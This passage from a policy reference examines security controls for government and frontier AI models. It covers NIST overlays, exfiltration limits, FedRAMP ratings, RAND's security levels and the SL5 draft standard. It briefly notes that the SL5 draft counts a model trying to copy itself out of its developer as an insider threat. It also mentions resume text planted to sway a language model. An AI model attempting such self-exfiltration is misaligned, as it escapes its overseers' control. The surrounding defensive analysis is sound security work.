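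NIST picked this list for risks specific to predictive AI and took the rest of the moderate baseline for granted, so controls from outside the baselines were bound to be prominent. The figure of 28 therefore doesn't measure the share of useful controls that the baselines lack. Some candidates are also puzzling, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment (PE-9(2)), which NIST lists without explaining how they relate to attacks on AI.

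The list also has gaps, and NIST calls it incomplete. It includes differential privacy (SI-19(6)) and records of where a model came from (SR-4), but not testing of suppliers' products (SR-6(1)), which the health agency needed for its downloaded model. Like MITRE's list, it leaves out RA-2, which covers categorizing systems.

A more basic limit is that NIST changes little in the controls themselves. An overlay can reword a control's requirement, fill in a detail that the control leaves open, or expand the accompanying discussion. For the 11 samples, NIST rewords no requirements and fills in only one detail, the timing of scans under RA-5. Its other additions are all discussion, which explains a control without adding to what it requires. So for the five samples already in the moderate baseline, the overlay would mostly give agencies advice on controls they already have. For the other six,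 the main benefit is that the overlay lists them.

SA-15(1) is an example of how an agency could use a listed control. NIST suggests that quality metrics include resilience against known attacks, and it expects agencies not to deploy a model that misses their metrics. The firefighting agency could reject any engine model whose prediction an attacker can move by more than five flights with small changes to the sensor readings. That would be a demanding test, since the experimental attack moved predictions by 65 cycles on average. But the agency chooses the metric, and if it chose accuracy on ordinary data, it would not learn how well the model resists attacks.

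SI-3(8) looks weaker. NIST recommends screening data for commands much as programmers screen for SQL injection, but the comparison doesn't hold for language models. Screening could work for sensor readings, where any text is suspicious, but it wouldn't catch an applicant who writes "exceptionally well-qualified" on a resume, because that isn't a command.

### Least privilege for programs

AC-6 is the best of the five sample controls that agencies should already have. NIST applies it to services, models and pipelines as well as people, and suggests giving the training pipeline, the inference service and the monitoring software their own identities instead of a shared account. Each would have access only to the datasets, model files and computers it needs.

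For the engine model, the agency might set permissions like this:

| Program | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Past readings and repair outcomes | Candidate weights |
| Inference service | Current weights and recent readings | Scores and work orders |
| Monitoring software | Scores and logs | Alerts |

The inference service is the most exposed of the three because it constantly receives new data. An intruder who takes it over can issue false work orders until someone notices. With a shared account, the intruder could also alter the weights and leave a backdoor that keeps working after staff clean the server. Separate accounts prevent this as long as the inference service cannot replace the weights it reads.

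An agency could pass an AC-6 assessment today with one shared account by arguing that the system as a whole has no more access than it needs. NIST's added text would give an assessor grounds to object, but the wording is only that organizations "consider" separate identities, so the agency could consider them and still keep the shared account.

Least privilege also doesn't touch the manipulated resume, because the applicant breaks no access rule.

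### Stopping a model from leaking

SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it sets, according to *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*, a copy of the control from the vendor Cloudaware. Exfiltration means getting information out of a system without permission.

NIST wrote its advice for predictive AI, but the letter-drafting model shows both parts well. Say the model has 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each, so the file is 14 gigabytes. The system produces 1,000 letters a day at about 2 kilobytes each, or 2 megabytes in total. If the agency capped outgoing data at ten times that amount, a thief would need

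14,000 MB ÷ 20 MB per day = 700 days

to send the whole file out. The cap is cheap and barely affects ordinary work. It protects the adapter much less. An adapter of 80 megabytes, which exposes the same claimants, would be gone in four days.

A cap on volume would not stop the leak of a single address, which takes up only a few bytes in an ordinary-looking letter, so the second part of the control matters more here. NIST wants the tests to look for ways to extract training data through the application itself, and notes that an attacker who already knows more can extract more. Testers at the benefits agency should therefore try partial claim records as well as names alone. They could also send the fraud model several thousand invented claims and see how closely they can copy the model from its outputs.

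NIST suggests setting the frequency of testing by how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the tests. Agencies make much the same judgments when they assign a FIPS 199 rating, so an agency that rates its model weights too low may also test them too rarely.

NIST applies SC-7(10) to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the grounds that exfiltration may do less harm during development and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. The assumption about harm seems wrong for these cases, because weights stolen from the development server on the last day of fine-tuning are as harmful as weights stolen from the finished system.

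FedRAMP, the cloud review program, already includes SC-7(10) in its own high baseline, as ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* shows. An agency could therefore get exfiltration tests from a cloud provider that meets that baseline but have none for a high-impact system on its own server.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The workshop behind the overlays was mainly about another project, which has moved a little faster. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until January 30, 2026. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that any organization can use, to three areas:

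- **Secure:** protecting the organization's own AI systems
- **Defend:** using AI to improve cyber defense
- **Thwart:** resisting attackers who use AI

Only the first area overlaps much with the overlays. The profile is meant to help managers decide which outcomes to prioritize, and the overlays are meant to help staff choose and implement controls. For example, a manager might use the profile to prioritize protecting the model's data, and staff would then use an overlay for SC-7(10) or encryption of stored files. Digital Health Insights reported that the concept paper makes the same division, presenting the profile as the more strategic of the two.

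The profile doesn't replace FIPS 199 or change any system's rating. It is nonbinding, although Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care. They could come to treat the overlays the same way, particularly because the overlays list controls that an auditor can look for.

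NIST has been collecting feedback on the overlays by email, at workshops and in a Slack channel, but its project page doesn't include the comments, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has challenged the moderate assumption. NIST has made at least one visible revision since the concept paper, merging four predictive AI examples into two.

### Overlays or new categories

NIST argues for overlays partly because many organizations already use SP 800-53. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software, and assessors can keep their existing procedures. NIST also stresses in its concept paper, MeriTalk reported, that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the equipment it runs on, which agencies already protect with these controls.

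An overlay also avoids burdening systems that don't contain a model. If NIST instead added SC-7(10) to the high baseline, every high-impact system would get it. Changing a baseline also requires a public review meant to build consensus. NIST has already written an overlay for another unusual technology, industrial control systems such as the power plant's.

Overlays should also be faster to produce, since NIST doesn't have to revise FIPS 199, but so far this advantage has been mostly theoretical. Nearly 16 months after the concept paper, agencies have 11 sample controls and a list of candidates. That is still more progress than on the revision of SP 800-60, which remains a working draft without any ratings.

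Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy requires agencies to implement a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls, but NIST says the AI overlays are voluntary. The agencies most likely to adopt one are those that already know their models need extra protection. OMB could address this weakness by requiring the overlays for some uses, such as those it labels high-impact AI.

Another objection is that SP 800-53 may not contain the controls that AI needs. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* offers a rough check. It compares SP 800-53 with 243 requirements for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group:

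| How far SP 800-53 covers the requirement | Number of requirements |
|---|---|
| Fully (85–100%) | 37 |
| Substantially (65–84%) | 161 |
| Partly (40–64%) | 43 |
| Weakly (1–39%) | 2 |

The average is 74.4%. These scores are judgments, and some of the explanations clearly belong to other requirements. For instance, the entry on separating kinds of prompts discusses fairness testing. Still, the scores show a typical gap, where SP 800-53 has a relevant control but lacks details specific to AI. Its control for managing changes includes nothing about model versions, and its control for backups includes nothing about copies of a model saved partway through training. An overlay can add this detail without a new control.

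The earlier cases also suggest that a shortage of suitable controls is a smaller problem than the failure to select them. The wording of the SP 800-53 catalogue is broad enough to cover the hospital's privilege rule under AC-4 and the engine-history check under SI-15. If NIST does find a gap, it can add a control. It asked reviewers to propose controls from outside SP 800-53, and it added several to the catalogue in 2025 for other reasons.

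The objection that overlays depend on the rating is harder to answer. An overlay can give the fraud-model repository SC-7(10), a control against exfiltration, but it can't correct the analyst's mistaken choice of General Information as the information type. A new information type could get the repository rated high, but the high baseline still wouldn't include SC-7(10). Agencies need both, and the argument over which is better wrongly assumes that they serve the same purpose.

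(Neither would deal with honest mistakes. NIST is considering separate guidance for responding to the harm they cause, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.)

NIST could include guidance on ratings in the overlays themselves. Its suggested overlay format includes a list of the types of information the systems handle, with System Development information among the examples. It also has a section on applicability, which can be a list of questions or a decision tree. In the January outline, NIST uses that section only to explain the overlay's purpose. NIST could instead begin the section by asking what a thief could do with a working copy of the model and what the worst result would be if someone acted on a false output. An analyst who had filed the fraud model under General Information would have to answer both questions before reaching the first control.

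## Commercial and frontier models held by their developers

An agency can add an overlay to a model on its own server, but many of the most capable models stay on the developer's computers, and agency staff see only the answers. FIPS 199 mostly doesn't require anyone to rate these models, even though the damage could be much worse than in any of the earlier cases if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights.

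### The federal boundary

Under Circular A-130, OMB's general policy on managing information, whether information or a system is federal depends on whom the work is for. Federal information is information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates, collects, processes, maintains or shares. A federal information system is one that an agency uses or operates, or that another organization operates on the agency's behalf.

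A company that trains a general-purpose model for millions of customers isn't creating it for the government. It seems much too broad to argue, as a lawyer could, that the company processes the weights for the government whenever the model answers an agency's question. Under that argument, the source code of every commercial database would become federal information as soon as one agency subscribed.

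NIST's authority has a similar limit. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes NIST's job as setting minimum requirements for federal information systems and notes that other organizations may use the draft voluntarily.

The answer therefore depends on who holds each copy of a model, and why:

| Copy of the weights | Does FIPS 199 apply? |
|---|---|
| On an agency's own server | Yes |
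| With a contractor that trained the model for an agency | Yes |
| In a commercial service that an agency uses | Partly, through the review of the service |
| On the developer's research computers | No |
| Of a model the developer hasn't released | No |

### What a FedRAMP authorization rates

The third row depends on FedRAMP, the cloud review program. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that this level covers CUI and that the Department of Health and Human Services got the newer GPT-5.6 models in late July.

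The level refers to the information that agencies put into the service. An agency still has to categorize its own system and then use a service at the same level or above. The benefits agency could run its moderate-impact chatbot on OpenAI's platform. The hospital would need a High service for its supply assistant once the assistant can change drug strengths.

One such service is Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that these models had High approval in Amazon's government cloud. At the other end of the scale, FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* entry lists Google's service as Low:

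| Service | FedRAMP level | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini for Government | Low | January 21 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Moderate | April 27 |
| OpenAI and NVIDIA models on Amazon Bedrock | High | June 25 |

FedRAMP describes its classes as reflecting the documentation and ongoing reporting that a provider has to supply, so this table does not rank the models by how dangerous they are. For example, GPT OSS is in the High row even though anyone can download its weights, and a thief who took Amazon's copy would therefore gain nothing.

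FedRAMP's scoping rules require a provider to include in the review every resource that is likely to handle agency data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The weights of a hosted model probably meet that test, because someone who altered them could corrupt the answers that agencies receive. But a thief who copied the weights wouldn't get any agency's prompts or files, unless the developer had fine-tuned the model on agency records. A reviewer who considers only agency data therefore has little reason to treat the weights as secret.

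The developer may also have other copies of the weights. OpenAI gives FedRAMP customers a separate government address for their requests, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. This helps keep agency traffic separate from other traffic, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can target the least protected one.

### The rating frontier weights would get

If Congress extended FIPS 199 to the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, the standard could apply to the weights of a model so good at finding software flaws that an attacker could use it to shut down hospitals.

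*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats the theft of weights as serious because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research. It cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer's filters and monitoring would no longer apply to the stolen copy.

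An analyst might rate the weights like this:

| Objective | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High | A thief could use the model in attacks that kill people |
| Integrity | High | A backdoor could affect every customer, including hospitals |
| Availability | Moderate | The developer has other copies, but many customers rely on the service |

Most of the harm from theft falls on people who have no connection with the developer. The rating can still be high, because the FIPS 199 definitions include harm to individuals, and deaths count wherever they occur.

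A strategic loss is harder to categorize. A rival government might steal a model that can do AI research and catch up by several years, without anyone dying and without the developer losing its own copy. On a narrow reading of FIPS 199, the analyst could rate the impact high only by counting the company's financial loss as major. NIST's 2020 baselines document also counts harm to other organizations and the nation, which is a much better description of this loss.

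Either way, the category rises with the harm only until it reaches the top of the scale. Both frontier models get the same rating as the hospital's supply assistant, and so the same baseline of 370 controls and enhancements. NIST wrote that baseline without addressing insiders or advanced persistent threats, who are probably the most likely to steal a frontier model. The agency or company would have to add the missing controls through tailoring, and the rating doesn't indicate how many to add.

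### Grading by attacker

RAND took a different approach. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacks the system should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Not specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Not specified |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal groups and insiders | 2 |
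| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

To decide which protections belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and used the experts' views to score how feasible each was for each group of attackers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND initially assigned each protection to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it blocks.

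For example, if an attack scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 across the five groups, the protection against it would go into SL3. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker groups but higher for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company could reasonably ignore those eight if it worries only about criminals, but not if it worries about foreign governments.

RAND's SL4 and SL5 security levels require much more than a high rating does. Compliance with FedRAMP High is one item in the SL4 list, which also includes everything from the three lower levels, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and a security team with experience of state attackers. SL5 adds further requirements.

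RAND wrote the levels for frontier models, but an analyst could extend the idea to the smaller models in this reference. An illustrative comparison with FIPS 199 might look like this:

| Model | Attacker to plan for | FIPS 199 confidentiality | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-drafting model | A curious employee or an identity thief | Moderate | SL3 |
| Flaw-finding model | A state hacking group | High | SL4 |
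| Frontier model that can do AI research | A state's top-priority operation | High | SL5 |

The last two models need very different protection but have the same FIPS 199 rating, because the rating depends only on how bad the loss would be.

An analyst who grades by attacker still has to judge consequences, because which attackers would bother to steal a particular model depends largely on what they could do with it. RAND acknowledges that its levels do not determine what security a model requires, so a developer needs a separate policy that matches models to levels.

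Attacker levels also go out of date faster than impact levels. A new method of attack doesn't change a FIPS 199 rating, but RAND warned that some of its feasibility scores, which describe 2024, could change substantially. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI is making attacks easier and cheaper. If criminals can now do what only states could do in 2024, some protections should move from SL4 to SL3.

RAND's single scale also puts insiders and criminal groups at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment. But the protections only partly overlap, so a company that meets most of SL3 could still be badly exposed to attacks by its own staff.

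Finally, RAND considered only theft, so its levels would be of little use for the health agency's drug-report model, where the weights are public and the danger comes from tampering.

### The SL5 draft

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to have the option of achieving it by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, so that organizations already using NIST's controls can see what is different.

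The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state. The main use case is a company close to automating AI research. At that stage, a model's value is expected to come more from the company's own research than from selling access.

The strictest rules apply to "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds and that the developer designates as needing SL5. This is a better starting point for weights than the SP 800-60 catalogue because the developer considers the model's capabilities rather than the government activity it supports. But Thiergart and colleagues set no thresholds. An organization that never designates a model breaks no obvious rule, as with information types under FIPS 199.

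They also go beyond RAND by including integrity and availability, and by protecting research, software, inputs and outputs as well as weights. They count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically for this threat.

### Isolated zones for the weights

The draft places all SL5 work on a network with no outside connections. Inside it are smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, for systems that need direct access to a covered model's weights. These zones have three main purposes:

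- keeping unapproved software away from the weights
- separating the weights from the less restricted computers where researchers run experiments
- preventing a thief from getting the whole file out, even if other defenses fail

For the last purpose, hardware limits how much data can leave. This applies SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration. The limit protects frontier models better than it protected the letter-drafting model because their weights can take up terabytes.

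Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company limits outbound data to 10 gigabytes a day for its own research. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy them. If the company sells the model to the public and 100 million people each receive 20 kilobytes of text a day, the answers alone total 2 terabytes a day. A limit high enough for that service would let a thief copy the weights in one day.

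Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. The draft also rules out outside connections, so agency staff couldn't use a covered model over the internet, as they use ChatGPT Enterprise, and would have to work from a facility inside the network. A developer that wanted to sell the same model through a FedRAMP service would need another copy outside the network, which would defeat much of the purpose.

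The limit also does not protect ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Because some of these fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, the paper relies mainly on compartmentalization, which means limiting how much of an idea any one person or system has. Like RAND's 2024 report, it leaves each organization to decide which insights deserve which level.

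### Where SP 800-53 runs out

The draft has entries for 43 controls and enhancements. Checking them against NIST's baselines gives:

| Lowest baseline with the control | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | PS-3, screening staff; SR-11, component authenticity |
| Moderate | 6 | AC-4, information flow; CM-7(5), running only approved software |
| High | 6 | SC-7(21), isolating parts of a system; SI-7(15), checking that code is signed |
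| None | 20 | AC-3(2), dual authorization; SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration |
| Not part of the baselines | 2 | PM-12, insider threat program; SR-13, supplier inventory |

Even the high baseline contains fewer than half of the 43 measures, so a high rating would leave a developer without much of what it needs against this particular attacker. Dual authorization, for instance, matters more to a company than to an intelligence agency, because a company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly. The count isn't a fair measure of the baselines' overall quality, because Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that take years to prepare and assumed that developers would separately adopt most controls from existing high-security baselines.

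Thiergart and colleagues write that the facility rules have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. They adapted the rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which US intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for their most sensitive secrets. The rules are meant to prevent people from entering unnoticed, outsiders from overhearing conversations, and equipment from giving off signals that someone nearby could read.

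In most of the earlier cases, the SP 800-53 catalogue contained a suitable control, and the agency's problem was selecting it. Here, the catalogue does not explain how to build the walls. PE-19(1) covers following national policies about stray signals, but the construction standards are in other documents. An overlay made only of SP 800-53 controls would therefore be incomplete, so the draft has a separate chapter on facilities.

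### The Berkeley profile and NIST's data center draft

Two other documents deal with developers' weights, and both are less strict. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance written at the University of California, Berkeley, lists NIST's high baseline as one of several options for protecting the confidentiality and integrity of unreleased weights. The others include the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-172, which gives extra requirements for protecting CUI.

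This avoids the categorization problem, because the developer can adopt the high baseline without finding an information type or arguing about a rating. But the other option, the Cybersecurity Framework, is less demanding because it lists only broad outcomes rather than the specific controls in the high baseline. A developer that wants to save money can choose the framework and still follow the profile. Barrett and colleagues refer readers to RAND's security levels for more detail and note that SL4 includes high-impact standards.

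NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, came out on July 27, 2026, with comments due by September 25. It divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. It also covers the main types of threat to such centers, including supply chain attacks, insiders, denial of service and tampered firmware. The draft describes categorizing the security requirements for training data and model weights as very important, but it suggests no ratings and no method for choosing them.

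FIPS 199 does not handle shared data centers well, because the customers, the model's owner and the operator each have something different to lose. When an agency uses an OpenAI model on Amazon Bedrock, the agency worries about its data, OpenAI about its weights and Amazon about malicious customers. The agency's category reflects only the concern about its own data.

The draft leaves out buildings, staff, supply chains, and power and cooling, which NIST plans to cover in a related project. These exclusions take in much of what the SL5 Task Force thinks developers need to start on earliest. Side by side, the approaches differ like this:

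| Approach | What determines the strength of protection | Buildings and staff |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 and NIST's baselines | How bad a loss would be | General controls |
| RAND's levels | The strongest attacker to stop | Included |
| SL5 draft | One very strong attacker, for models the developer designates | Detailed rules |
| Berkeley profile | The standard the developer picks | Depends on the standard |
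| SP 800-239 draft | Nothing yet | Outside its scope |

### Cost and feasibility

Experts disagree about how much the strongest protections would help, though they agree much more about SL1 and SL2. Some told RAND that SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the first group is right, developers would waste a great deal of money on SL5. If the second is right, SL5 may not stop those states regardless of how much developers spend.

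Experts disagreed most about protections that slow down researchers. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some saw as inexpensive and very effective and others as useless and harmful to normal work. They may disagree about these limits partly because they are imagining different uses, since a limit that suits a research laboratory can ruin a public service.

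Strict security requirements can make it harder to train a model at several sites at once. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together. The SL5 draft requires each Weight Enclave to stay in one building, and staff must carry any data above the transfer limit between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites impossible, and they ask whether anyone can secure long-distance connections well enough to relax the rule.

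Their other open questions are just as basic:

- **Staff:** Can a company vet its employees well enough without government help? It can't run the checks that a government can, and some state laws may restrict how closely it monitors people.
- **Poisoned data:** Can anyone reliably detect text or images designed to corrupt a model? The draft requires developers to screen all outside data, although its drafters consider the best current methods insufficient against skilled attackers.
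- **Chips:** Will AI chips with the necessary security features be available in time? Designers have to include these features years before production.
- **Buildings:** Does it mean much if a company certifies its own facility? The draft gives this job to the company's security chief or site security manager, where intelligence agencies rely on government accreditation.

Some protections for model weights are developing slowly. In 2024, the experts RAND interviewed strongly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a computer processes it. RAND expected it to become practical for protecting weights in the near term. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial chips, whose makers don't claim to protect them against physical attacks.

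The drafters reply to these objections that developers don't have to adopt SL5 yet. They want a developer to be able to adopt it within six months of deciding to, which requires ordering chips and planning buildings well in advance. Paying for this preparation is easier to defend than paying for the whole system now. But if a model turns out to be more capable than its developer expected, the weights could spend six months under weaker protection, and the developer can't take back a copy stolen during that time.

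### Who would have to comply

No federal civilian rule requires a developer to follow RAND's levels, the SL5 draft or the Berkeley profile. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments list security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed doesn't mean these officials endorse all of it. A developer that designates a model as covered takes on large costs and gives up ordinary online sales of the model, while a competitor that sets its threshold a little higher avoids both.

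Agencies have much less freedom under FIPS 199, which allows no waivers. The government could put some of the same pressure to comply on developers through its purchases. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley notes that contractors already have to follow SP 800-53 under FedRAMP and says agencies may eventually write SP 800-239 into contracts too. It encourages companies to ask NIST for flexibility before that happens. In defense contracting, section 1513 would require security based on the harm theft would cause, once the Pentagon writes the rules.

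Contracts could close part of the gap that FedRAMP leaves. An agency buying access to a hosted model could require the developer to protect every copy of the model's weights to SL4, including copies on its research computers. But the requirement would cover only models that the government buys access to. The SL5 draft is most concerned with models that a company keeps for its own research, which no agency contract covers.
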